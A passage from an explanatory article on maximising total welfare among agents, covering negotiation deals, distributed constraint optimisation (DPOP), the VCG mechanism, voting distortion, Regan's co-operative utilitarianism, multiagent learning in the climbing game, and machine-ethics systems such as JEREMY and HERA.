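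Machine learning can help tell the easy cases from the hard ones. *Learning Structural Hardness* used 20 features of an auction to predict how far the greedy method would fall below the best possible total, and chose an algorithm accordingly. On a mixed set of auctions, the welfare totals were 0.51% below the best possible. But on standard benchmarks its neural networks did not beat ordinary integer programming solvers, so an engineer with a large allocation problem should probably try such a solver first.

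### Deals that raise the total

A central solver needs everyone's utilities, and the agents may not trust anybody to run it. They can instead start from any allocation and trade. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) studies selfish agents that hold indivisible items and accept a deal only if it leaves them better off after any money they pay or receive. Payments within a deal add up to zero, and the paper proves that a deal can therefore benefit all its parties exactly when it raises total welfare.

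A deal raises total welfare exactly when payments among the parties can leave every one of them better off. If every party gains more utility than it pays, their combined gain is greater than their combined payments, which add up to zero, so total welfare rises. Conversely, if a deal among n parties raises total welfare by D, each party can pay its own gain minus D/n, where a negative payment means it receives money. The payments then add up to D − D = 0, and every party ends up better off by D/n.

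Any sequence of such deals therefore ends at the optimum, whichever deals come first and even if no agent cares about total welfare. Each deal raises the total, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation, and because the number of allocations is finite, trading has to stop. It can't stop below the maximum, because moving straight to the best allocation would raise the total, so the agents would still have a deal that benefits everyone involved.

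The argument relies on deals of any size being possible. In an example from the paper, two agents value two items as follows.

| Items held | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 3 |
| X and Y | 7 | 8 |

Agent 1 starts with both items, for a total welfare of 7. The best allocation gives both to agent 2, for a total of 8. The agents cannot reach it by trading one item at a time. Agent 1 would lose 4 by handing over X or 5 by handing over Y, and agent 2 would gain only 3 from either, so no payment could satisfy both. If agent 1 hands over both items together, it loses 7 and agent 2 gains 8, so both are better off by 0.5 if agent 2 pays 7.5.

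Allowing somewhat larger deals doesn't solve the problem in general. Endriss and colleagues showed that any deal that doesn't split into separate deals between different groups of agents can be necessary for reaching the optimum, however many agents and items it involves. For each such deal, they could construct utilities and a starting allocation that make it necessary, even when every agent rates each bundle as either 0 or 1.

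One-item deals are enough to reach the greatest total welfare if each agent's utility for a bundle is the sum of its utilities for the items. Total welfare is then also a sum over items, so whenever it is below the maximum, some item is worth more to another agent than to its current holder, and those two can trade it.

Agents that negotiate still face the computational problem, because they may have to search through all possible reallocations to find the one deal that raises total welfare. But if they run out of time, they keep the improvements they have already made, since every earlier deal raised total welfare.

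Agents may also need to pay each other to reach the greatest total. If agent 1 holds an item worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2, passing it on would raise the total by 3, but agent 1 will refuse unless agent 2 pays. Endriss and colleagues showed that agents without money, who accept any deal that helps someone and harms nobody, will reach a Pareto optimal allocation, but its total may be far below the maximum. Even with money, an agent may understate its interest in a deal to pay less, and a deal that would have raised the total may then fall through.

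### Passing messages between neighbours

In many systems each agent affects only a few others. A delivery robot, for example, has to coordinate only with the robots that share its corridors. A distributed constraint optimisation problem models such a system. Each agent sets the values of its own variables, and each constraint assigns a utility to every combination of values of the variables it connects. Agents exchange messages only with their neighbours, the agents they share a constraint with, and try to maximise the sum of the constraint utilities. This sum equals total welfare if the constraints together count every affected person's gains and losses exactly once.

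*Solving Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems Using Logic Programming* (Le, Son and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three agents that each choose 0 or 1. Every pair of agents shares a constraint, with the same utilities for all three pairs.

| Lower-numbered agent's choice | Higher-numbered agent's choice | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

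Petcu and Faltings's Distributed Pseudo-tree Optimization Procedure (DPOP) solves such problems exactly. The agents first arrange themselves in a tree in which any two agents that share a constraint lie on the same branch. In the example, agent 1 is at the top, agent 2 in the middle and agent 3 at the bottom.

The agents then pass information up the tree. Agent 3 adds the utilities of its two constraints to find its best choice for every combination of the other two agents' choices.

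| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 chooses 0 | Agent 3 chooses 1 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 8 + 8 = 16 | **16** |
| 0 | 1 | 5 + 20 = 25 | 8 + 3 = 11 | **25** |
| 1 | 0 | 20 + 5 = 25 | 3 + 8 = 11 | **25** |
| 1 | 1 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 3 + 3 = 6 | **40** |

Agent 3 sends the four best values to agent 2, which adds the utility of its own constraint with agent 1. If agent 1 chooses 0, agent 2 gets 5 + 16 = 21 by choosing 0, or 8 + 25 = 33 by choosing 1. If agent 1 chooses 1, agent 2 gets 20 + 25 = 45 by choosing 0, or 3 + 40 = 43 by choosing 1. Agent 2 therefore reports 33 and 45 to agent 1.

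The agents now pass decisions back down. Agent 1 chooses 1 and tells agent 2. This choice allows a total of 45, while choosing 0 would allow at most 33. Agent 2 chooses 0 and passes both choices to agent 3, which also chooses 0. The three constraints yield 20 + 20 + 5 = 45, the highest total of the eight joint actions, although no agent saw the whole problem.

The computation DPOP needs depends on how densely the agents are connected. According to the survey *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (2016), the number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But the largest table has about dʷ rows, where d is the number of values a variable can take and w is the largest number of variables higher up the tree that one table has to cover. Suppose thirty agents with two choices each stand in a row and affect only the agents next to them. They have over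 a billion joint actions, but each table needs only two rows. If all thirty affect one another, the bottom agent's table has 2²⁹ rows, or about 537 million, and DPOP saves very little computation.

Better software inside each agent can raise this limit. Le and colleagues replaced DPOP's hand-written local solver with a general-purpose solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming. Their version was up to a hundred times faster and solved some problems on which the original ran out of memory.

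ADOPT, which searches through partial solutions, uses far less memory than DPOP but can take time exponential in the number of agents. Maximum Gain Message (MGM) does not guarantee an optimal result. Each agent tells its neighbours how much it could improve the result by changing its own choice, and changes only if its gain is the largest among them. Two hunters in the stag hunt who both start by hunting hares would never switch to the stag under this rule, because their total would fall from 6 to 4 if one switched and rise to 8 only if both did. The Distributed Stochastic Algorithm makes some choices at random to avoid getting stuck in this way, but it does not guarantee an optimal result either.

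*Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can coordinate in this way. One of its three tasks was graph colouring, in which neighbours must choose different colours. This is easy when there are more colours than any agent has neighbours, because an agent can always find a free one. With only three colours, a choice in one place may cause a conflict far away. Agents that received part of an algorithm as pseudocode consistently did better than agents that received only a description of the task, so being able to discuss a problem with their neighbours was evidently not enough to give the agents a good method for solving it. Pseudocode based on simple local rules helped across a wide range of cases, while pseudocode from exhaustive search tended to help less.

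### Getting agents to report honestly

All these methods use whatever utilities the agents supply, and an agent may gain by lying. In the three-plan example, with its original numbers, the third agent gets 1 from plan A and 6 from plan B. If this agent claims 15 for plan B and the system adds up the reports, the reported totals for A, B and C become 21, 27 and 20. The system then picks B, and the true total falls from 21 to 18.

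The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism removes this incentive by charging each agent for the harm it causes the others by being present. It first picks the plan with the highest reported total. For each agent, it then finds the best total the others could have had without that agent, subtracts their total under the chosen plan, and charges the agent the difference. If every agent reports honestly, the mechanism picks plan A and charges the following amounts.

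| Agent | Best total for the others | Their total under plan A | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 (plan B) | 11 | **1** |
| 2 | 13 (plan C) | 11 | **2** |
| 3 | 20 (plan A) | 20 | **0** |

If the third agent falsely claims a value of 15 for plan B, plan B is chosen, but the others receive 12 instead of 20 and the agent has to pay the difference of 8. It gains 5 from the switch, so the lie leaves it 3 points worse off. If it lied to obtain plan C, it would gain 3 and pay 4.

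Each agent does best here by reporting its utilities truthfully, whatever the others report. An agent's utility minus its payment equals its own utility from the chosen plan, plus the others' reported utility from that plan, minus the best total the others could have had if the agent were absent. The agent's report does not affect the amount subtracted, so the agent benefits most when the sum of the first two terms is as large as possible. The system maximises this sum if the agent reports truthfully. The second-price auction is a simple case, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values an item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 7 pays 7 whether they bid 10 or 12.

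The mechanism needs money, or something else agents can pay with, and it assumes that a unit of money is worth one unit of utility to everyone. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, a rule without payments or randomness either gives some voter a reason to lie or lets one voter dictate the result.

It also collects more than it pays out. The three agents pay 3 points between them, and in Garrido-Merchán's auction the two winners pay 4 and 3. If the money leaves the group, the three agents keep only 21 − 3 = 18, which is no more than plan B would have given them without payments. Returning the money can bring back the incentive to lie. If the agents share it equally, the third agent receives 1 when everyone is honest. If this agent claims 8 for plan B instead of 6, plan A still wins, but the other two now pay 3 each and the third agent's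 share rises to 2. *A System for Distributed Mechanisms* (2007) mentions earlier work on running the mechanism without a central operator, including a method for returning some of the payments.

Agents can also cheat together. If agent 1 claims 12 for plan A and agent 2 claims 11, neither pays anything, because each agent's exaggeration cancels the other's payment. The agents still get the best plan here. But if plan B were worth 12 to the third agent, it would have the highest total, 24. Agents 1 and 2 could then each claim 30 for plan A and get it without paying, even though its true total is only 21.

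Finally, the payments work only if the system finds the true optimum, which can be very hard. Suppose the auctioneer with items X and Y uses the greedy method to save time. The third bidder honestly offers 9 for the pair and wins, but under the formula it must pay 11, the total the other two would have had without it. It would have done better to offer less than 6 and lose. An approximation that usually finds good allocations may therefore still reward dishonesty.

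### When agents can only rank the options

People can often say which of two plans they prefer without being able to say by how much. A system that has only their rankings may miss the plan with the highest total welfare, even if everyone reports honestly. Multiplying the third agent's utilities by five changed the best plan from A to B but didn't change any agent's ranking. A deterministic rule based on rankings must choose the same plan in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

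In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion as a measure of this loss. For a given set of rankings, it is the highest total of any option divided by the total of the option the rule chooses, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings. The distortion of a rule is the largest such value over all possible sets of rankings. If the rule chooses at random, the divisor is the expected total. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) interprets a distortion of α as a guarantee of at least 1/α of the best total. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1, which is another way to make different people's numbers comparable.

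Suppose 51 of 100 voters prefer X to Y and the other 49 prefer Y. The majority chooses X, but the voters' utilities might be as follows.

| | Utility of X | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 51 voters who rank X first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each of 49 voters who rank Y first | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25.5** | **74.5** |

Y has 2.92 times the total of X because its voters care a great deal about the outcome and the X voters barely care. With a smaller majority, the ratio gets closer to 3. If the voters split evenly, the totals are 25 for X and 75 for Y. Tossing a coin then gives an expected total of 50, so the ratio of Y's total to the expected total is only 1.5.

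Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, proved that in the worst case, each voter always divides their utility equally among some number of their top options and gives the rest nothing. This left few enough possibilities for them to calculate exact values for small elections. They looked at scoring rules, which give an option points for its place in each voter's ranking. A deterministic scoring rule chooses the option with the most points, while a randomised one gives each option a chance of winning in proportion to its points.

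| Options | Best deterministic scoring rule found | Best randomised scoring rule | Lower limit for any randomised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.870 | 1.835 |
| 4 | 8.333 | 2.188 | 2.092 |
| 5 | 11.418 | 2.474 | 2.303 |

With five options, the deterministic rule guarantees only about 9% of the best total, and the randomised one about 40%. The gap widens as options are added. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) summarises the known results for m options: the best possible distortion grows in proportion to m² for deterministic rules and to the square root of m for randomised ones. Randomised scoring rules of this kind also give voters no reason to lie and need no payments. But they leave the result partly to chance, and a hospital may find it hard to justify a lottery that picks the less popular plan.

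Some familiar voting rules don't guarantee any fraction of the greatest possible total welfare. *Optimal Voting* (2026) credits Procaccia and Rosenschein with showing this for the Borda count, which gives four options 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from a voter's first choice to their last. Suppose one voter ranks the options P, Q, R, S; a second ranks them R, Q, P, S; and a third ranks them S, Q, P, R. Q wins with 6 points, ahead of P with 5, although nobody ranks it first. If every voter cares only about their favourite, Q's total welfare is zero.

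However, the worst case may be a poor guide to ordinary elections. *Optimal Voting* also cites experiments in which voters preferred options close to them in a space of possible positions, and Borda typically produced much higher total welfare than other rules. Someone who has the ballots can also calculate an upper limit on distortion for those particular ballots. If 90 of 100 voters prefer X to Y, choosing X gives a distortion of at most 55/45, or 1.22, far below the general limit of 3. Ebadian and colleagues give a fast algorithm for calculating this limit and another for finding the lottery with the lowest distortion for a given set of ballots.

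Stronger assumptions about utilities also lead to better guarantees. One approach treats voters and options as points in a space and measures each voter's dissatisfaction by the distance to the chosen option. The best deterministic rule then keeps total dissatisfaction within 3 times the minimum, however many options there are. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, the corresponding factor for the best randomised rule is between 2.1126 and 2.13713.

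Ghasemi and colleagues study options that arrive one at a time, such as job applicants whom a committee must either reject for good or keep in place of the current favourite. If each voter's utilities add up to 1, the distortion of deterministic rules in this setting grows with the number of voters as well as the number of options. For a committee of 64 and ten applicants, every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least 423, so it might choose someone whose total utility is less than 0.25% of the best applicant's. They also found a randomised rule whose guarantee does not get worse as the committee grows.

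## If every agent aims at the greatest total welfare, do they reach it?

Suppose every agent wants the greatest total welfare, knows everyone's utilities and reports its own honestly. The agents still choose separately, and the best action for each may depend on what the others do. *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) gives an example in which two such agents both act correctly and still miss the best result.

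Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other's choice. The table gives the total value of each result.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each could have changed only his own action, and pushing alone would have lowered the total from 6 to 0, so each did the best act available to him. Both therefore satisfy act utilitarianism, although the total is 4 units lower than if both had pushed. They would also have satisfied it by both pushing, so the theory does not determine which of the two results they reach.

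Regan argues that if all agents satisfy act utilitarianism, the best result is always possible but not guaranteed. In any best joint action, nobody can raise the total by changing only their own part, but the same is true of some worse joint actions. The button example is a common-payoff game with two Nash equilibria, and unlike in a social dilemma, no agent has an incentive to defect.

The stag hunt becomes the same kind of problem when the hunters are utilitarian. With the payoffs given earlier, a selfish hunter should hunt the stag only if the other is more than 2/3 likely to do so, while a utilitarian hunter should do so if that chance is above 1/3. Utilitarian hunters can therefore coordinate on the stag more easily, but they will still both hunt hares if each confidently expects the other to do so.

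### Attempts to rescue act utilitarianism

Most people think it is obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that rational, well-informed agents of goodwill would both push, as if they had planned it together. Regan also finds it obvious that both should push, but points out that Mackie never uses the act-utilitarian principle in his argument. If Poof doesn't push, the principle requires Whiff not to push either.

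Whiff might instead treat both of Poof's choices as equally likely. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing an expected value of 3, so he pushes, and Poof does the same. But this result depends on the particular numbers. Regan changes one of them, making the total 5 instead of 0 when Whiff alone pushes. By the same reasoning, Whiff still pushes (7.5 against 3), but Poof does not (5.5 for not pushing against 5 for pushing). The total is then 5, less than if neither had pushed.

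Even if the theory must require the same act of agents in identical positions, they may still miss the greatest total. Whiff and Poof would both push, since that is the best act for both. But in another of Regan's examples, the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Acting alike then yields at most 3, and the agents satisfy act utilitarianism only if they act differently. J. J. C. Smart, a leading act utilitarian, suggested that in cases like this each agent should randomise, using the probability that would be best if everyone used it. Here each agent would push with a probability of 80%, for an expected total of 3.2, which is still below 4.

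Peter Singer proposed giving each participant an equal share of the credit for what a group achieves. Regan tests this on 100 agents, of whom at least 60 must take part to produce a benefit. Anyone who stays out can do a separate good worth 1. If the benefit is worth 110 and 99 agents are already taking part, the last agent, Jones, would get credit for 1.1 by joining, so he joins. This adds nothing to the benefit, and he gives up the separate good. If the benefit is worth 50 and 59 agents are taking part, his share would be 0.83, so he stays out and the group loses the benefit.

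### Promises and conventions

Whiff and Poof could agree beforehand to push. But if either is going to break the agreement, the other does best to break it too, so both can break it and still satisfy act utilitarianism.

D. H. Hodgson had gone further in 1967, arguing that act utilitarians who know each other to be act utilitarians could not use promises. A promise is useful if the hearer comes to expect the promised act. But the speaker will perform the act only if it has the best consequences, which may depend on whether the hearer expects it. The hearer knows this, so she has no reason to expect the act unless she thinks the speaker expects her to rely on it, and he has no reason to expect that unless she already expects the act. Hodgson made the same argument about telling the truth.

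Singer and Mackie replied that even a slight initial effect on expectations would grow, because each party's confidence would strengthen the other's. In the buttons example, Whiff does best to push whenever Poof is more than 3/8 likely to push, so a promise that raises that chance from 30% to 40% would make pushing Whiff's best choice. Regan objects that the promise need not raise the chance, since the hearer can ignore it. Mackie had imagined calling "Go to your left!" to someone about to collide with him on the pavement. Regan answers that if people had no established practice of speaking to each other, the other walker would more reasonably take the noise for vocal exercise.

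David Lewis replied to Hodgson by appealing to conventions, which he defined as regularities that people follow in a recurring situation because they expect others to follow them. Once people generally tell the truth, a hearer has evidence that a statement is true, and a speaker who wants good results has a reason to be truthful. Allan Gibbard defended act-utilitarian agreements along similar lines. This is a good answer because it shows that act utilitarians can benefit from promises and language. But act utilitarians could also satisfy their theory in a society where everyone ignores agreements, because one person who kept them would achieve nothing.

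One person can start a convention by example only if others will follow. Regan discusses a dictatorship with 1,000 subjects, where an uprising succeeds if at least 500 join. If fewer join, it fails and the rebels are executed. Anyone who tries to organise an uprising is also executed. Jan Narveson suggested that somebody should start the uprising by running through the streets with a gun. If the others are too frightened to follow, that person dies for nothing, and everyone who stayed at home has satisfied act utilitarianism.

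### Rules that would be best for everyone

Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it conforms to the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. In the button example, the rule is to push, and two agents who follow it get 10. But if Poof is selfish or confused and does not push, a rule-following Whiff pushes alone and the total is 0 instead of 6. Amending the rule to "push unless the other agent won't" avoids this, but then both agents also follow the rule when neither pushes, so they can again end up with 6 instead of 10.

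Regan wanted a theory without either fault, and called the property he was looking for adaptability. A theory is adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best result they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proved that no theory can be adaptable if it only specifies which act to perform.

In the button example, if Poof does not push, an adaptable theory must require Whiff not to push, because pushing alone yields 0 and not pushing yields 6. It must likewise require Poof not to push if Whiff does not. So when neither pushes, both satisfy the theory but get 6 instead of 10. An adaptable theory must therefore cover how agents decide as well as what they do.

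### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, requires each agent to take five steps.

1. Be ready to do your part in the best plan for whoever turns out to be co-operating.
2. Find out which other agents are also ready, understand the situation, and can identify the co-operators.
3. Find out what everyone else will do.
4. Work out the best plan for the co-operators, given what the others will do.
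5. Do your part in it.

If Whiff and Poof are both ready to co-operate, each identifies the other, sees that pushing together is best, and pushes. If Poof is selfish and will not push, Whiff finds no one to co-operate with and leaves his button alone, as an act utilitarian would, which saves the 6. If both are selfish and neither pushes, each performs the act that the procedure would have recommended, but neither satisfies the theory because neither has followed the procedure. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of the book, highlights this difference between following a theory and merely conforming to it.

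The second step is the hardest. Whiff has to know whether Poof is co-operating, which depends partly on whether Poof knows that Whiff is, and so on without end. In Regan's account, agents can co-operate without holding infinitely many beliefs if they have a few correct beliefs about the situation and each other's intentions, and no false beliefs about what the other believes.

Agents who all aim at the greatest total welfare can still miss it if one of them makes a mistake. Suppose Poof wants to co-operate but wrongly concludes that only Whiff should push. If Whiff checks only that Poof is willing, Whiff pushes alone and the total is 0. Whiff could also check Poof's reasoning for errors, but Poof may then make a mistake in his own checking step, and a further check would have the same weakness.

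Regan avoids an endless series of checks by having the agents repeat the same ones. Each agent starts with a list of all the others and removes anyone who will not carry the procedure through properly. It works out the best plan for those who remain, then looks for anyone on the list who has made a mistake. If it finds any, it removes them and plans again. Otherwise, it checks whether the remaining agents are ready to stop planning and act. If some are going to plan again, it does too, and removes those who are stopping, since they would miss a late mistake. When everyone left on the list is stopping, it carries out the plan. Regan proves that the procedure always ends after a finite number of steps, and that agents who follow it without error identify all the others who do, and no one else.

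This proof is about agents whose beliefs are correct, and it does not explain how agents acquire correct beliefs. If Whiff and Poof are both willing but each wrongly thinks the other is not, neither pushes and they lose the same 4 units as before. The theory improves on act utilitarianism because they now fail to satisfy it, whereas they satisfied act utilitarianism, but this doesn't help them push.

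For practical use, Regan recommends a simpler version in which an agent estimates how many people in each kind of position are co-operating, without identifying them individually. He also admits that following the procedure can do harm. The time and effort it takes may outweigh the benefits of co-ordination. In his most extreme example, a mad telepath will blow up a department store if he detects Whiff using co-operative utilitarianism. Whiff could first use the theory to decide whether to use it on the buttons, but that might also provoke the telepath.

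The procedure also needs a unique best plan. When the best result requires exactly one agent to push, Whiff and Poof may correctly identify each other as co-operators and still not know which of them should push.

### Asking what "we" should do

Economists and philosophers reached a similar idea from game theory. In a handbook chapter on collective intentionality, Gold discusses Hi-Lo, a game with the same structure as the buttons. Two players each choose "high" or "low". Both choosing high and both choosing low are equilibria, but high is better for both players. It seems clear that they should choose high, but standard game theory can't recommend it, because each player's best choice depends on what the other will do.

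Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning to explain such choices. The lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* quote Bacharach's definition, in which a person works out the best feasible combination of actions for the whole team and then does her part in it. She asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the other will do?" For Whiff and Poof, the only answer to the first question is to push.

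Team reasoning changes the question each agent asks but not the payoffs. Making agents less selfish would not have the same effect, because Whiff and Poof already want the same thing.

Team reasoning also raises the question of who belongs to the team. On Sugden's account, a team exists to the extent that its members regard themselves as members. If Whiff regards himself and Poof as a team but Poof doesn't, Whiff may push alone. Bacharach's theory can allow for this possibility. Suppose each agent independently reasons as a team member with probability q and otherwise leaves the button alone. If team reasoners push, the expected total is 10q² + 6(1 − q)², which is more than 6 only if q is above 3/4. At lower values, the team does best by leaving the buttons alone. A team reasoner therefore needs evidence about the other agent too, unless the team's membership is common knowledge.

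Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, objects to the way act utilitarians treat other people's choices as fixed facts. Those people are often moral agents too, and what they do depends partly on what they think they ought to do. Hayward concludes that utilitarians should reject act utilitarianism and accept both individual and team reasons as fundamental. The two conflict when Poof is not going to push, since Whiff's part in the best joint action is then the worst thing he can do. Co-operative utilitarianism resolves this particular conflict by including only actual co-operators in the plan. (Whether a group can have an obligation that none of its members has individually is also a question in deontic logic.)

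### The climbing game

Computer scientists call the same difficulty equilibrium selection. It matters most when agents have to learn a game by playing it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually favours the actions that have brought high rewards. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studied pairs of learners that always received the same reward as each other.

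They compared two kinds of learner. An independent learner keeps an estimate Q of the reward from each of its own actions and ignores the other agent. After receiving a reward r, it updates the estimate for the action it took to Q + λ(r − Q), where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly it learns. A joint-action learner observes what both agents did and keeps an estimate for every combination of their actions. It also counts the other agent's past actions to predict the next one. Both kinds explore widely at first, then increasingly choose the action with the highest expected reward.

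The table shows their climbing game, with the averages added. Agent A chooses a column and agent B a row.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | **11** | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| **A's average** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best joint action is a0 with b0, for a reward of 11. But while B is still choosing almost at random, a0 gives A an average reward of −6.33, because it often coincides with b1. A therefore prefers a2, which averages 3.67. B prefers b2 for the same reason, so the agents first settle on a2 and b2, for a reward of 5.

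B then discovers that b1 raises the reward from 5 to 6 as long as A keeps choosing a2, so it switches. A discovers that a1 yields 7 against b1 and switches too. They stay there because they can't reach 11 by changing one action at a time. If either agent tries its part of the best joint action alone, the reward drops from 7 to −30. If B chooses only between b0 and b1, a0 becomes A's best action only when b0 is more than about 77% likely.

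Under Claus and Boutilier's convergence theorem, both kinds of learner will almost certainly reach an equilibrium if learning and exploration meet suitable conditions, but it may not be the best one. Joint-action learners did not do much better than independent ones, although they can learn that a0 and b0 together yield 11. They weight that reward by how often the other agent has chosen its half of that pair, and the other agent has nearly stopped choosing it. They resemble act utilitarians in responding to what others will probably do.

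In experiments with another of their games, the agents were less likely to reach the best payoff when the penalty for a mismatch was larger. Two joint actions yield 10, a safe one yields 2, mixing up the two good ones yields a penalty k, and the remaining combinations yield 0. If the agents play at random, each risky action averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe one averages 2/3, so the safe action looks better at first whenever k is below −8.

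### What later methods add

Claus and Boutilier also tried making joint-action learners more optimistic. In the simplest version, an agent judges each action by the reward it would bring if the other agent chose the best match. This directs both agents towards the reward of 11 in the climbing game. It did badly in the penalty game with k = −10, because the two good joint actions have the same reward and the agents may aim at different ones. When each agent also considered how likely the other was to choose the match, they reached a reward of 10 every time. A mixture of ordinary and optimistic estimates also did, with fewer losses along the way. Claus and Boutilier described these experiments as preliminary.

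Later researchers gave independent learners a similar optimism. In hysteretic learning, an agent raises its estimates quickly after good results and lowers them slowly after bad ones. Lenient learners ignore many low rewards early on, when their partners are still exploring. Both approaches treat a bad result as a partner's mistake, which is risky if rewards vary by chance. Suppose the 7 in the climbing game were a coin toss between 14 and 0. An agent that remembered only its best results would prefer it to a guaranteed 11.

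If one designer controls all the agents, a convention may be the simplest solution. In the game where exactly one agent should push, the designer can give that job to the agent with the lower serial number. The agents may also be able to communicate, but then they need a shared way of turning messages into commitments. Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2002), in *Formalizing Collaborative Decision-making and Practical Reasoning in Multi-agent Systems*, divide the process into four stages: noticing that co-operation could help, forming a group, reasoning together, and negotiating an agreement. They consider communication essential but say a model must allow for failure, since an agent may later adopt an incompatible goal or the task may turn out to be impossible.

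Central training avoids much of the problem because one program learns the values of joint actions and then assigns each agent its part. Such a program would find the 11 easily. With many agents, the table of joint actions becomes too large, so a common shortcut is to represent each joint value as a sum of one number for each agent's action. This cannot represent the climbing game. If it could, the entries for a0 with b0 and a1 with b1 would have the same total as those for a0 with b1 and a1 with b0, but the totals are 18 and −60. Regan's buttons cannot be represented this way either, since the corresponding totals are 16 and 0.

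Recent theory has made the limits of central planning clearer. Garrido-Merchán explains that treating a common-payoff game as a single planner's decision problem preserves its best value but loses information about which of several equally good joint actions each agent will choose on its own. A team problem in which each agent sees only part of the situation can also be converted exactly into a problem for one planner. The conversion requires a complete model of how the situation changes and what the agents will observe, so agents that have to learn from experience can use it only with further assumptions. Experiments by Rachmut and colleagues showed that language models have not removed the coordination problem either.

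Regan's example shows that sharing an aim is not enough to co-ordinate agents. Whiff and Poof want the same result, know the whole table and make no mistake by act-utilitarian standards, but they can still end up with 6. To be sure of 10, each needs a reason to expect the other to push, which their shared aim does not give them.

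## How are consequences and welfare written as logical rules?

A program can derive the utilitarian choice in the prisoner's dilemma from a few statements because the payoff table lists every result. A hospital robot has no such table, so its program must specify which actions are available, what each one causes, whom it affects, and how good or bad each effect is. The program also needs a rule that compares the total value of each action's effects.

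Researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how machines should treat people, have expressed consequences and welfare as logical rules in several formal languages. These encodings differ mainly in how much the program computes rather than being given by a person.

### JEREMY

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program named after Bentham, as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism, which says that the right act is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. The user describes an action and names each person it affects. For each person, the user picks one of five levels, from "very pleasurable" (scored as 2) to "very displeasurable" (−2), and one of three likelihoods (scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two scores for each person, adds up the products, and recommends the action with the highest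 total, or several actions if they tie.

Suppose a robot can bring Ann a painkiller at night, passing two sleeping patients on the way, or wait until morning.

| | Deliver now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, in pain | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Ben, asleep | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Carla, asleep | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0.6** | **−0.8** |

JEREMY would recommend delivering now. Bentham's own arithmetic also took account of how long a pleasure lasts, so the fuller formula is:

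total net pleasure = sum over everyone affected of (intensity × duration × probability)

If morning is an hour away for Ann, but Ben and Carla would each lie awake for four hours, delivering now scores 1.6 − 2 − 2 = −2.4 and waiting scores −0.8, so the robot should wait. JEREMY has no input for duration, so its users have to account for it when they choose a level of pleasure.

The scores also make people's welfare comparable by stipulation, since "very pleasurable" is worth exactly twice "somewhat pleasurable" for everybody. One very pleased person therefore can't outweigh three somewhat displeased people when all the effects are equally likely, but would if "very" scored 4.

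Anderson and colleagues argue that a machine could follow the theory at least as well as people do, because it calculates strictly, favours nobody and can consider every possible action. They are right about the arithmetic, but JEREMY considers only the actions and people that its user enters. If the user forgets Carla, her lost sleep is left out of the total. JEREMY's designers abandoned it because the theory could permit killing one person to save five, not because of this limitation. They later built systems that weigh several duties.

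### Causal models and the HERA library

A program with a model of cause and effect can work out the consequences of an action. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that does this. It can be used to judge the same situation by several ethical principles, including utilitarianism.

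A person first describes the situation in a causal agency model, in which every action and consequence is a variable that is either true or false. In the trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander throws a switch, which sends it down a side track where it will kill one.

| Part of the model | In the trolley problem |
|---|---|
| Actions | a₁: throw the switch; a₂: refrain |
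| Consequences | c₁: the one person dies; c₂: the five die |
| Causal equations | c₁ := a₁; c₂ := ¬a₁ |
| Utilities | c₁: −1; ¬c₁: 1; c₂: −5; ¬c₂: 5 |
| Intentions | by a₁: to prevent c₂ |
| Options | a₁ alone is true, or a₂ alone is true |

Each consequence has one equation that gives the conditions under which the consequence is true. No consequence may depend on itself, either directly or through other consequences. The program can therefore evaluate the consequences that depend only on actions first, then those that depend on consequences already evaluated, until every variable has a value.

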